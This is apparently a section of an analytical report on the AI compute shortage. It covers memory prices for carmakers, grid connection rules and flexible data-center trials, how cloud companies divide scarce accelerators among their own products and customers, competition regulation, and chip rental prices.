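AI demand affects many industrial firms more through memory prices than through the price of chip-hours, because the shift to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) leaves less conventional DRAM for office PCs, cars and factory computers.

Microsoft said in its January call that customers bought server software and PC makers built up stocks in the last quarter of 2025, before memory prices rose further. This stockpiling and the end of support for Windows 10 helped revenue from Windows on new PCs grow by 5%. Microsoft forecast that this revenue would fall by roughly 10% in the next quarter as stocks came down, but said the outcome was harder than usual to predict, partly because of memory prices.

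Cars have been hit harder. LPDDR4, an older type of memory that many cars use, cost about 70% more in January 2026 than a year earlier, according to *What the DRAM chip shortage really means for OEM strategy in 2026* (S&P Global, 2026). In February, Ford's finance chief, Sherry House, said the company had enough supply but faced pressure on prices (Ismail, *The Next Car Chip Shortage Is Coming. Blame AI*, 2026). By July, cars with advanced digital features were among the products worst affected, and carmakers in China faced especially sharp shortages, according to *AI demand-driven memory crunch leaves smart cars exposed* (Huang, 2026).

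In November an executive at Bosch, the German car-parts maker, said higher memory prices had added about €2 billion to the group's costs, according to Yicai Global's *Rising Memory, Chip Prices Eat Into China's Auto Industry Profits*. Bosch also estimated that memory, circuit boards and capacitors together would add 2,000–3,000 yuan ($300–450) to the cost of a gasoline car with basic driver assistance in 2027. The increase would be 4,000–8,000 yuan ($600–1,200) for an electric car with some advanced features and up to 25,000 yuan ($3,750) for the most elaborate models.

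Chinese carmakers have little room to absorb this cost. Their profit margin on complete vehicles was 1.5% in the first half of 2026. At October's average price of 154,000 yuan for electric and other new-energy models, that is about 2,300 yuan per car, less than the extra cost Bosch expects for the electric car. Average prices have fallen since 2023, so carmakers may find it hard to pass the cost on.

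So far, carmakers have mostly been able to get memory by paying more. They can't sell a car without the chips its systems need, so they will pay far above the usual price if the car still makes a profit. S&P Global's *2025–2026 DRAM Shortage* (2026) forecast that the shortage would affect prices and features more than output, at least at first. In 2021, by contrast, a lack of simpler chips stopped production lines.

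Paying more for memory may help buyers less in 2027. Most of that year's supply is already sold, leaving buyers other than cloud and AI companies with 60–70% of what they requested, according to TrendForce figures cited by Yicai Global. The true shortfall may be smaller, because buyers who expect their orders to be cut have reason to ask for more than they need. But S&P Global expects older types of memory to become unavailable at any price after 2027, which would force carmakers to redesign systems that still depend on them.

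High memory prices alone don't mean that chips are going to the wrong users. The case for intervening is stronger if carmakers leave out driver-assistance features, because those features also protect people outside the car. S&P Global expects some of these features to become harder to get. Any remedy would have to address memory itself, since reserving cloud accelerators wouldn't help a carmaker that has run out of DRAM.

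## Energy operators: users of compute who also supply its power

Most energy operators need less compute than a large carmaker does, and their purchases of accelerators barely affect the shortage. But utilities and grid operators also decide when a data center gets power and on what terms, so they can keep a finished site from opening.

### What energy operators compute

Grid operators forecast weather and demand, choose which power plants to run, and study how new plants and customers would affect the grid. Energy traders increasingly use AI too. In November 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, advised traders to test and audit AI-generated strategies regularly. It also warned that relying on AI is no defense against a charge of market manipulation, according to Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides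 Compliance Guidance* (2026).

Oil and gas companies use far more compute. To decide where to drill, they send sound waves into the ground, record the echoes and calculate a picture of the rock. The Italian company Eni has a supercomputer with almost 14,000 AMD accelerators, partly for this work. Oil and gas companies have the largest demand for compute among energy companies, but not the most urgent, because this seismic imaging can usually wait a few days.

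A connection study simulates the grid with a new plant or customer added, then repeats the simulation with each important line or generator out of service. Testing 1,000 possible failures under 10 combinations of season and demand takes 10,000 simulations. These can run in parallel, so more compute shortens this step. It helps less with the delays that occur when earlier applicants withdraw or change their plans and engineers have to repeat studies.

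### Planning one evening's power

Choosing which plants to run is more urgent. Suppose a small grid expects demand of 1,000 megawatts from 6 to 10 p.m. and has these plants, all with invented figures:

| Plant | Maximum output | Cost per megawatt-hour | Starting up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas plant | 600 MW | $30 | Already running |
| Steam plant | 300 MW | $50 | $15,000 and eight hours' notice |
| Peaking plants | 300 MW | $200 | A few minutes, at no charge |

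The operator looks for the cheapest plan that meets demand:

minimize Σ(cᵢEᵢ + sᵢuᵢ),

where Eᵢ is the energy from plant *i*, cᵢ is its cost per megawatt-hour, sᵢ is its start-up cost, and uᵢ is 1 if the plant has to start and 0 if it doesn't. No plant may exceed its maximum, and no power line may overload, even if another line fails.

Wind farms are forecast to supply 200 megawatts, which leaves 800 for the other plants. The gas plant is cheapest and provides 600. Supplying the last 200 megawatts for four hours takes 800 megawatt-hours, which would cost 800 × $50 + $15,000 = $55,000 from the steam plant or 800 × $200 = $160,000 from the peaking plants. The operator should therefore start the steam plant, and must decide by 10 a.m.

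If the operator has only an old forecast of 400 megawatts of wind, the gas plant seems to be enough, so the operator leaves the steam plant off. When the wind falls short in the evening, the peaking plants have to fill the gap, and the mistake costs $105,000. A corrected forecast would be worth that much if it arrived at 9:30 a.m., but almost nothing if it arrived at 10:30.

A real grid has hundreds of plants. Scheduling 1,000 plants for each hour of a day involves 24,000 on-or-off decisions. The software can't try every combination, so it rules out large groups of plans at once. PJM, the grid operator for a region that stretches from Chicago to the mid-Atlantic coast, takes offers until 11 a.m. and aims to publish the next day's schedule by 1:30 p.m. It then adjusts the output of running plants about every five minutes. This software runs mostly on ordinary processors, so it adds little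 to demand for accelerators.

AI weather forecasts use few accelerators. Google DeepMind trained its GraphCast model on 32 TPUs for about four weeks, or about 21,500 chip-hours, which would cost about $86,000 at $4 per chip-hour. The model produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute on one chip, for about 7 cents. It still needs a description of the current weather, which conventional supercomputers prepare.

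Google has also used machine learning to predict the output of 700 megawatts of wind farms 36 hours ahead, so that it could promise deliveries to the grid in advance. In 2019 it reported that this had raised the value of the wind power by roughly 20% compared with making no advance promises. An ordinary forecast might have captured part of that gain. Google didn't publish how much compute the system used.

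A grid operator therefore needs guaranteed access to compute more than it needs a large amount of it. Keeping two accelerators on standby all year would cost about $70,000 at $4 an hour each, less than the operator in the example loses in one bad evening.

### Waiting for power, and paying for it

A developer that wants to connect a data center applies to the local utility or grid operator, which studies whether existing lines and plants can serve it. If they can't, someone has to build more. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study, found that some utilities reported waits of up to 7 to 10 years. Transformers alone took two to five years to arrive. Queues also fill with speculative requests, because until recently it cost little to ask for power in several places and build in only one.

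Under firm service, the grid must deliver a customer's full power at all times, even on the hottest afternoon of the year, so it often needs new equipment. Interruptible, or non-firm, service lets the grid cut the customer off when supply is tight. It works like priority service, but the main benefit may be an earlier connection instead of a lower price.

Someone also has to pay if a utility builds a substation for a data center that never opens or uses less power than planned. In Ohio, new data centers above 25 megawatts must pay AEP Ohio, a utility, for at least 85% of their reserved capacity for up to 12 years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NARUC's Tony Clark Guards State Rate Authority* (2026). A site that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 60 would pay for 85. By March 2026, 36 states had such tariffs for large users in place or pending. The House of Representatives passed a bill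 in September that would have directed states to consider making the largest users pay their full cost, but it stalled in the Senate.

Some buyers have volunteered to pay. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to cover the full cost of grid upgrades for its data centers and to bring new generation online to match their use. It said it would estimate and cover the effect of their demand on other customers' prices until that generation is running. The promise applied to sites that partners develop for Anthropic's own work. Anthropic also rents much of its compute from cloud companies, and for capacity it leases in existing data centers, it said only that it was exploring further steps.

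### FERC's orders of June 18, 2026

On June 18, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify their rules for large electricity users or change them within 60 days. Its FERC announcement lists five areas for reform:

- faster and clearer studies of requests for power
- protection for other customers against paying a large user's costs
- rules for users that share a site with a power plant
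- new services for users that can reduce their demand
- studies of new power plants that would serve large users nearby

Each operator also had 30 days to report how it would secure enough generation. The orders apply to customers that need at least 50 megawatts at a single site, although operators may propose other definitions, according to National Law Review's *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection* (2026). A factory that needs that much power therefore faces the same rules as a data center.

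The FERC fact sheet also includes limits. States keep their authority over retail rates and where power plants go, and grid operators should leave time to complete agreements that are nearly final. Only states can therefore protect household bills, although FERC can stop one transmission customer from shifting costs to another.

PJM's July auction for future generating capacity fell 6,831 megawatts short of the amount needed for reliable service in 2028–29. PJM proposed a special purchase of up to that shortfall, but FERC suspended the plan until February 2027, partly because PJM hadn't shown that it would divide the cost fairly, as National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction* explains. New plants built under the plan might not run until 2032.

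PJM also wanted to cut off new large users first in an emergency if they hadn't arranged matching generation. In October FERC rejected that part of the plan because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). FERC commissioner David Rosner still thinks data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers (Fox 32 Chicago, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*). But he wants state regulators to write those rules and grid operators to use voluntary cuts first.

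After FERC extended the deadline, all six operators filed proposals between November 13 and 19. The table draws on *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (Holland & Knight, 2026) and *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026). It lists the wholesale prices above which the operator would cut off non-firm users.

| Grid operator | Region | Main proposals | Cutoff price per megawatt-hour |
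|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | Chicago to the mid-Atlantic | One 12-month study for users and power plants together; flexible users must cut within five minutes | None; cuts on instruction |
| MISO | Much of the central US | $250,000 nonrefundable application fee; users pay for upgrades even if they never build | $100 |
| SPP | Great Plains | A cap on how much other customers contribute to upgrades | $25 |
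| NYISO | New York | A choice of firm, non-firm and zero-withdrawal service | $200 |
| ISO-NE | New England | Users with firm service must bring new power supply | $250 |
| CAISO | California | Local utilities stay in charge; an interim flexible connection | None listed |

SPP's cap would limit other customers' contribution to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million in total, whichever is less. A 50-megawatt factory could receive the full $500,000 per megawatt, while a 500-megawatt data center would get at most $50,000 per megawatt and pay the rest itself over up to 40 years.

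Under PJM's plan, any qualifying large user could choose among several kinds of service, including three new ones. Of these three, firm contract demand has the highest priority. Non-firm service is available only when lines have room and there is no emergency, but it carries no charge for generating capacity, according to the legal site Mondaq. Interim service covers the period until the grid can provide firmer service. These are service classes because users choose among them, whereas PJM's rejected plan would have created an actor tier by ranking new large users below everyone else.

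None of this speeds up connections right away. PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days and expects to accept the first applications for its faster study in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). If the study takes 12 months, its first results will arrive in late 2028. Howland reported in *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process* (2026) that MISO has proposed a 120-day study for users above 200 megawatts that pair with new generation in the same zone.

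### Texas decides who goes first

Most of Texas has its own grid, run by ERCOT and largely outside FERC's control, so the state could settle by law what PJM could not. Senate Bill 6, which took effect in June 2025, covers new users of 75 megawatts or more. They must pay at least $100,000 for a connection study and disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere in the state, which discourages speculative applications. They must also contribute to the cost of their connection.

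Large users that connect after 2025 must be equipped so that they can be cut off in an emergency before blackouts are imposed on everyone else. ERCOT can also tell sites with backup generators to run them. The law exempts some critical facilities. It also adds a voluntary program that pays large users to reduce demand when ERCOT expects an emergency. These rules rank users mainly by size and date of connection, so a new training center and a new data center that serves hospitals could rank equally unless the second qualifies as critical.

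### How much room flexible users could create

Grids have spare capacity most of the year because planners build for the few hours when demand is highest. Norris and colleagues estimated how much constant new demand 22 of the largest American grid areas could supply if the new users cut back whenever total demand would exceed what planners had prepared for. These areas cover 95% of national peak demand. The third column converts the annual cut into the equivalent hours of complete shutdown.

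| Share of yearly use given up | New demand the grids could add | Equivalent full shutdown | Average length of a cut | Of which PJM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 22 hours a year | 1.7 hours | 13.3 GW |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 44 hours a year | 2.1 hours | 17.8 GW |
| 1% | 126 GW | 88 hours a year | 2.5 hours | 23.6 GW |

These figures are upper limits more than forecasts. The study leaves out bottlenecks on power lines and the time plants take to start up or change output, and Norris and colleagues say the country will still need new plants and grid upgrades. PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centers, so its spare capacity would run out fairly soon even if the new users were willing to give up 1%.

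The estimate also depends on how much users can cut their power use. In nearly 90% of the hours with a cut, at least half of the new demand could stay on. In the remaining hours, users would have to cut more than half, which trials with working AI clusters haven't yet done.

Emerald AI, which sells software for this purpose, ran the best-known trials with partners including Nvidia and the Electric Power Research Institute. The table draws on *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) for the Phoenix trial and on *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) for the two newer ones.

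| Trial | Equipment | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, May 2025 | 256 A100s | Training, fine-tuning and inference | 25% less power for three hours, after a 15-minute reduction |
| London | 96 Blackwell Ultra chips, 130 kilowatts | Training, fine-tuning and batch inference | 30% less within 40 seconds; cuts of 10–40% for up to ten hours |
| Virginia and Illinois | Two sites with 80 H100s and 60 kilowatts each | Inference | 10% of traffic moved to Illinois while Virginia cut its power for three hours |

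In Phoenix, the team sorted jobs by how much they could slow down over three to six hours. Jobs in the strictest group could not slow down at all, and the others could slow by up to 10%, 25% or 50%. The software then limited the chips' power, paused jobs or gave them fewer chips. In 33 experiments with 212 jobs, every job stayed within its allowed slowdown.

The result depends on having enough work that can slow down. In one of the four mixes of jobs, 14 of the 32 machines ran inference that could not be slowed down. If all machines use the same amount of power, the other 18 would have to cut their use by 44% to reduce the total by 25%. The team had also profiled the jobs beforehand, which made it easier to predict how the jobs would behave.

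The London test was harder because the software had no information about which jobs would start or finish. Over five days it received 22 requests, some without warning, and met all of its more than 200 targets for power and speed of response. Several requests replayed real events, such as a 2019 lightning strike and the surge in demand when football viewers switch on their kettles at a break. The London response would easily have met PJM's five-minute limit, but the 15-minute reduction in Phoenix would have been too slow.

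The Virginia trial dealt with inference, which can't simply be postponed. When the site limited its chips to 375 watts, software sent some requests to Illinois, and users in Virginia would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for a reply to begin. The traffic came from a test program, though, and the Illinois site used only 3.1 kilowatts more. Moving work also requires spare chips at the other site, which are hard to find in a shortage. All three trials were tiny compared with a 100-megawatt data center, where cooling and power equipment must also respond.

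### What a megawatt earns

A data center that can reduce its demand may still not want to. Suppose accelerators rent for $4.08 an hour, close to what an H100 cost in April, and one megawatt runs 500 of them. An hour of that power then brings in

500 × $4.08 = $2,040 per megawatt-hour.

This assumes 2 kilowatts per accelerator, including cooling and other site loads. OpenAI's Abilene site uses slightly more. The London cluster used 1.35 kilowatts per chip, or about 1.76 if cooling and other building loads add 30%. At 1.76 kilowatts, a megawatt would earn around $2,300. The estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues for a 100-megawatt site works out at about $2,700 per megawatt. If customers rent the chips only 60% of the time, the $2,040 estimate falls to about $1,220. The result is uncertain by a factor of two, but even the low end is far above the price of electricity.

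Wholesale power in the United States usually costs well under $100 per megawatt-hour. At $50, electricity costs 2.5% of the $2,040 that computing earns per megawatt-hour, so its price would have to rise about fortyfold before an operator earned more by switching off. Prices can rise that far in Texas, which allows up to $5,000 in a severe shortage, but only for a few hours in a bad year.

If price were the only factor, other industries would shut down long before data centers as electricity prices rise. An aluminum smelter, for example, uses about 14 megawatt-hours per tonne. If aluminum sells for $2,800 a tonne, the smelter takes in $200 for each megawatt-hour it uses, and it has to buy its raw material out of that.

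Cheaper service isn't much of an incentive either. PJM's last capacity auction cleared at $325 per megawatt per day, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation*. A data center that avoided this charge for a year would save about $119,000 per megawatt, which it earns in 58 hours. If PJM interrupted its service for longer than that, the data center would lose more than it saved.

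An earlier connection is worth far more. Giving up 1% of its yearly use would cost a 100-megawatt site about $18 million a year in lost rent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a year late would cost $543 million, as much as 30 years of those interruptions. Developers should therefore accept interruptible service if it gets them connected even a few months sooner, and grid operators can ask for a lot in return.

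There are limits to what grid operators can ask of computing sites. Under SPP's proposal, the grid would cut a site off whenever the local price passed $25, even though an hour of computing earns about 80 times as much. Ordinary prices are often above $25, so the site could be idle for much of the year. Such a service probably suits bitcoin miners, or sites with their own generators, better than an AI data center.

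Once connected, a data center has a reason to ignore a request to cut back, so the penalty has to be large. PJM would suspend a flexible customer for 120 days after one failure to cut back and end the service after a second. A 100-megawatt site with no other source of power would lose almost $590 million of rent in 120 days, which is a much stronger reason to comply than any likely price of electricity.

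If voluntary cuts aren't enough, cutting power to data centers before homes usually makes economic sense. The consultancy Brattle estimated for ERCOT in 2024 that an outage costs Texas customers about $35,000 per megawatt-hour on average, many times what a data center earns from the same amount of power. But those earnings understate the loss when people depend on the service. An hour's outage would cost the insurer with 500 claims handlers far more than it pays for its tokens, but would do little more than delay a training run. A utility can see how many megawatts a site uses but not which jobs it is running, so it would do better to order a partial cut and let the data center choose which work to stop.

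## How cloud companies divide capacity between themselves and their customers

Even on ordinary days, the owner of a data center decides whose work runs, and the largest cloud companies use their own data centers as well as renting them out. Microsoft rents out accelerators through Azure, sells AI assistants under the Copilot name and trains its own models, called MAI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from Azure and supply models for Copilot, but also compete with it for business customers. Microsoft has also invested in both labs. Amazon and Google have similar conflicts of interest.

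A cloud company can gain by keeping a chip that an outsider would use better, much as a lab can gain by bidding extra to keep chips from its rivals. Suppose a rival assistant would pay Microsoft $4 for an hour on a chip, while Copilot would earn only $3 from that hour. If Microsoft would also gain $2 from customers who leave the rival because it lacks the chip, it makes $5 by keeping the chip and $4 by renting it out.

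### Microsoft's order of priority

On an investor call on January 28, 2026, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company allocates new chips first to the Microsoft 365 and GitHub Copilots because their sales and use are growing quickly. Research and product development come next, and Azure customers get the remainder. On the October 2025 call, Hood had said that Azure probably accounted for most of the revenue Microsoft was losing to the shortage.

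Azure's revenue grew by 39% in the last quarter of 2025. Hood said growth would have been "over 40" if Azure had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous six months. Azure's revenue passed $100 billion in the year to June 2026, up 41%, so it was at least $71 billion the year before, or about $18 billion a quarter. One percentage point of growth is therefore worth about $180 million a quarter, roughly the revenue from renting out 20,000 accelerators full-time at $4 an hour. Microsoft added nearly a gigawatt of capacity in the last quarter of 2025 alone, enough for up to 500,000 accelerators at 2 kilowatts each, although some of it runs ordinary servers.

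Hood's comparison probably understates what Azure customers gave up. Her figure of "over 40" could mean 41 or 48. GPUs that came online in December brought in little revenue before the quarter ended but would bring in much more over a full year. The comparison also leaves out older GPUs that Copilot and the research teams were already using. However, Hood didn't subtract what Copilot would have lost without the new chips. Revenue also doesn't show how many customers Azure turned away or what they would have done with the capacity.

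The order of priority affects some Azure customers more than others. Hood said many of the GPUs Microsoft was buying were already under contract for most of their useful life, and some of the largest customers had contracts for all of it. OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion in future revenue that Microsoft had under contract. Microsoft can't easily move the contracted chips to Copilot, so the shortage probably most affects customers who rent capacity as they need it.

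### The argument from lifetime value

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued on the January call that the company shouldn't maximize just one of its businesses. While chips are scarce, he wants to divide them to get the highest lifetime value, which is the total profit from a customer over the years it stays. He also counts compute for research as an investment in later products.

Microsoft could be right to use a chip for Copilot even if renting it out would earn more today. Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft*, a blog post for Directions on Microsoft, that many customers get 20–40% off Copilot's list price of $30 a month. Suppose a firm pays $21 a month per user, and each user needs 6 chip-hours a month (an invented figure). Copilot then brings in $3.50 per chip-hour, less than the $4 an outsider would pay.

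But the chip-hours each user needs can fall. On the July call, Microsoft (2026) said it had quadrupled the throughput of Copilot workloads since the start of the year, while conversations per user had nearly doubled in a year. If these changes halve the chip-hours per user, the same subscription brings in $7 per chip-hour. A customer who rents chips from Microsoft by the hour would keep the benefit of its own software improvements.

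This is a good argument from the point of view of Microsoft's shareholders, but lifetime value measures only what Microsoft earns. A customer who finds it hard to leave has a high lifetime value even if another company's product would serve it better. So the argument justifies Microsoft's order of priority from everyone else's point of view only if customers can switch fairly easily.

### What changed after January

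Azure's growth rose in each of the next three quarters, and Microsoft described its choices differently on each call.

| Call in 2026 | Azure growth | How Microsoft described its choices |
|---|---|---|
| January | 39% | Copilots first, then research, remainder to Azure |
| April | 40% | New supply balanced among Azure, its own applications, research and replacing old servers |
| July | 43% | Extra capacity for Azure sold quickly |
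| October | 48% | One pool, divided according to demand |

In April, Hood expected Microsoft's own products and Azure customers to keep competing for capacity, and said it would probably stay short through at least 2026. *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), from the October call, suggests that customers were getting more of the benefit when Microsoft used its chips more efficiently. Hood said the company tries to give the freed capacity to Foundry, the Azure service on which customers build with AI models. Foundry's revenue more than tripled in a year. Engineers also found underused ordinary processors, and Microsoft rented out that capacity too.

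Microsoft may still be following its January order of priority, since it can give new GPUs to Copilot first and let Foundry use the capacity that engineers save elsewhere. Demand still exceeded supply in October, and Hood's forecast of 49–50% Azure growth for the following quarter relied partly on further savings.

The growth figures are also an imperfect measure of how much capacity outside customers receive. Some of July's growth came from GitHub Copilot, one of Microsoft's own products, which the company then counted under Azure. By October, Microsoft was reporting GitHub Copilot with its office software instead. Higher revenue per token, which requires no extra chips, also raised Foundry's sales in the October results. The share of chip-hours that goes to outside customers would be a better measure, but Foley noted in July that Microsoft had given no new figure for how it splits capacity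 between its own products and its biggest customers.

### Disputes inside Google

Google has to divide computing power between research and customers, and also among research projects. Its researchers disagree fiercely over which projects deserve it, according to *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times.

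In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a prominent AI researcher who had left to start a company. Less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favor of another project, and soon afterward he left for OpenAI. The order of events suggests that compute played a part in his decision but doesn't prove it.

The Journal's other claims about Google come from unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, sometimes overrides the formal process and moves compute to projects he considers important. They also said Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until he became its chairman in August, had expressed frustration about how little compute went to long-term research.

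If these accounts are right, teams inside the company that owns the chips aren't guaranteed access to them. Long-term research is at a disadvantage because its results are years away, while a product team can point to this quarter's users. Brin's interventions could correct that bias or make it worse, depending on which projects he picks. The report gives no figures for how much compute he moved or what the projects achieved, so it is weak evidence on whether Google divides its chips well. But it does show that a cloud company can ration chips internally by seniority and persuasion as well as by expected profit.

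### Choosing among outside buyers

Cloud companies are selective about outside buyers too. On the October 2025 call, Nadella said Microsoft had turned down some demand it could have served because that demand was too concentrated in one customer, location or type of equipment. He didn't want a business whose customers bought only accelerators, without storage or ordinary computing. A year later he said Microsoft might sell to large buyers if the price was right, but would otherwise wait and build a broader customer base.

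Frontier labs still use a lot of Microsoft's capacity. Microsoft's cloud revenue was more than $214 billion in the year to June. Nearly 90% of that came from customers other than the labs, so the labs accounted for at least $21 billion. An analyst on the October call put OpenAI at 11% of Microsoft's revenue for the latest quarter, or about $10 billion.

In May 2026, Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, agreed to lease more than 300 megawatts of computing capacity to Anthropic, a competitor of xAI that Musk had publicly criticized. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, had visited Musk at xAI's offices in late March to arrange a deal.

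At the earlier estimate of $2,040 per megawatt-hour, 300 megawatts would earn about $5.4 billion a year. The lease is part of a larger deal worth up to $45 billion over several years. SpaceX therefore had good reason to rent to a competitor if its own lab couldn't use the chips as profitably. From early 2027, it can end the chip lease at short notice if xAI needs the capacity.

Meta, by contrast, decided against providing capacity to Anthropic for the time being, according to unnamed people in the same Hindustan Times article. It debated the request after Anthropic's Dario Amodei phoned Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, to ask.

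The report gives no reason for Meta's decision. Meta might have had more valuable uses for the chips, thought the price was too low, or wanted to avoid strengthening a rival. An outsider can't tell which without knowing what Anthropic offered and what Meta did with the chips instead.

### Should owners have to treat customers equally?

A non-discrimination rule would stop a cloud company from giving its own products better access to computing capacity than comparable customers get. Competition lawyers call such favoritism self-preferencing.

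Suppose a cloud company brings 100 units of capacity online. Its own teams want 60 and its customers want 80. If its teams go first, customers get 40 units, half of what they asked for. If both sides get the same fraction of their requests, customers get 57 units and the company's teams get 43. This second method doesn't account for what the work is worth, and it gives both sides a reason to ask for more than they need.

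A rule that required Microsoft to charge its Copilot business the same price as outside customers would do much less, because Microsoft would be paying itself. It could still improve transparency. If Copilot regularly earned less from a chip-hour than Azure could charge for it, investors and regulators would see that Microsoft was giving up money to favor its own product, and could ask why.

One argument for letting owners decide how to divide capacity is that restrictions could discourage investment. Microsoft expects to spend about $170 billion on data centers and other equipment in 2026, and might spend less if it had to share new capacity with rivals on equal terms. Amazon has said that stricter European rules risk discouraging investment, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act*. This effect is probably weak during the current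 shortage, because a lack of chips, memory and power limits construction even when companies have the money. It could matter more for buildings that Microsoft expects to use for 25 years.

Owners also know more than a regulator about their machines and workloads, and can reassign chips much faster. The same engineers can improve a model, its software and the hardware together, which is one way Microsoft got more work out of its Copilot chips. If Microsoft had to divide each week's capacity by formula, it might lose some of these gains.

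The case for a rule is strongest where customers depend on one cloud company. A British inquiry found in July 2025 that customers very rarely switch providers and that few small and medium-sized customers use more than one, according to Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions*. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Azure each had up to 40% of the British market. A shortage makes customers more dependent, because a competing cloud may have no spare chips. The cloud company could then slow down a customer's rival product just by making that customer wait longer for chips.

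Microsoft's earnings calls don't show it refusing capacity to anyone for competing with Copilot, and Azure's rapid growth makes a broad policy of withholding capacity from customers unlikely. But growth across all of Azure could hide poor treatment of a few rivals. To decide whether a strict rule would do more good than harm, a regulator would need to know how long different customers wait and what share of new chips Microsoft keeps. Requiring companies to report those figures would be a less burdensome first step than dividing the chips by formula.

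### What competition authorities have done

A July 2025 inquiry recommended that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would have let it impose rules on how they behave. On March 31, 2026, the CMA instead accepted voluntary commitments to reduce the fees customers pay to move data out and to make the two clouds work better with others. Kirkwood's *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (2026) describes a debate over whether the commitments do enough about the market's structure. The law firm Steptoe is more favorable in *UK Competition And Markets Authority Accepts Voluntary Commitments* (2026), calling the decision pragmatic and noting that the CMA is short of staff.

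The CMA also opened a separate investigation into Microsoft's business software. One concern is that Microsoft makes programs such as Windows Server more expensive or harder to run on other clouds, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft*. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (October 2026) would have given Microsoft strategic market status for this software. Neither the voluntary commitments nor the concerns behind the investigation address who gets scarce accelerators first. Lower exit fees give Azure some reason to treat customers better only if those customers can find capacity elsewhere.

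The European Union may impose binding rules sooner. In June 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary view that AWS and Azure should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, even though they don't meet its numerical thresholds. The Commission found that both seem to keep much of the extra cloud demand from AI within their own ecosystems, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition*. TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* puts AWS's share of the European market at about 30% and Azure's at 25%. AWS argues that the market is already competitive and that another EU law, the Data Act, covers moving between clouds. Microsoft says the Commission is ignoring Google Cloud's growth.

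On November 30, CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reported, citing two unnamed people, that the Commission would confirm both designations within weeks. Gatekeepers already face limits on favoring their own services, and the two clouds would also have to meet new conditions that the sources didn't describe. It is therefore unclear whether the rules would cover the order in which Azure allocates chips. The companies would have six months to comply, so even a decision in December 2026 would probably not change how they divide capacity before mid-2027.

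## Rental prices, brokers and futures

A customer that can't get chips from its usual cloud company may turn to a neocloud, a company that buys accelerators mainly to rent them out. With either kind of supplier, the hourly price depends on how long the customer commits and whether the supplier can take the chips back.

| Type of rental | Price per hour | Certainty | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
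| On-demand | Usually high, and can change daily | Customer keeps the chips once it has them, but may find none | Can stop at any time |
| Interruptible | Usually lowest | Supplier can take the chips back at short notice | Can stop at any time |
| Reservation for weeks or months | Fixed in advance | Chips for set dates | Pays for the whole period |
| Multiyear contract | Fixed, usually below the on-demand price | Most secure supply | Pays for years, used or not |

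The spot price is the going rate for chips available now. A longer contract protects the customer if the spot price rises but costs it money if the price falls. The rent for Nvidia's H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in the year to October 2026, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Hindustan Times. A firm that signed in October 2025 therefore paid 37.5% less than one that signed a year later.

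Even a signed contract doesn't guarantee chips. Arcee, an open-source AI start-up, secured money and capacity from an infrastructure partner, but the deal collapsed when the partner's data center ran late. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) treats reserved capacity much like a loan, as a promise the other side may default on. Some start-ups are desperate enough to sign with providers that have poor security or weak infrastructure.

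### What chips rent for

Buyers and sellers negotiate most rental prices privately, so each published price covers only part of the market. The April figures below come from Hindustan Times, the November contract prices from IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*, and the late-November prices from Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*.

| Period in 2026 | Chip and type of rental | Price per chip-hour | Original source |
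|---|---|---|---|
| Two months to April | Blackwell, spot | Rose from $2.75 to $4.08 | Ornn |
| Year to October | H100, one-year contract | Rose 60% | SemiAnalysis |
| November | B300 and GB300, two Blackwell models, on contract | Fell 10% in a month | SemiAnalysis |
| Late November | Blackwell, small clusters from SpaceX | Cut from $15–15.50 to $10–12 | SemiAnalysis |
| Late November | H200, completed deals | $6.53 | Ornn |
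| Late November | H200 from SpaceX, for early 2027 | About $5 | SemiAnalysis |

Ornn, a data provider that also designs financial products based on chip rental prices, reported an H200 price in late November that was 60% above its Blackwell price in April. The H200 is the older chip, so rents probably rose a lot between those dates, unless the two figures cover very different deals.

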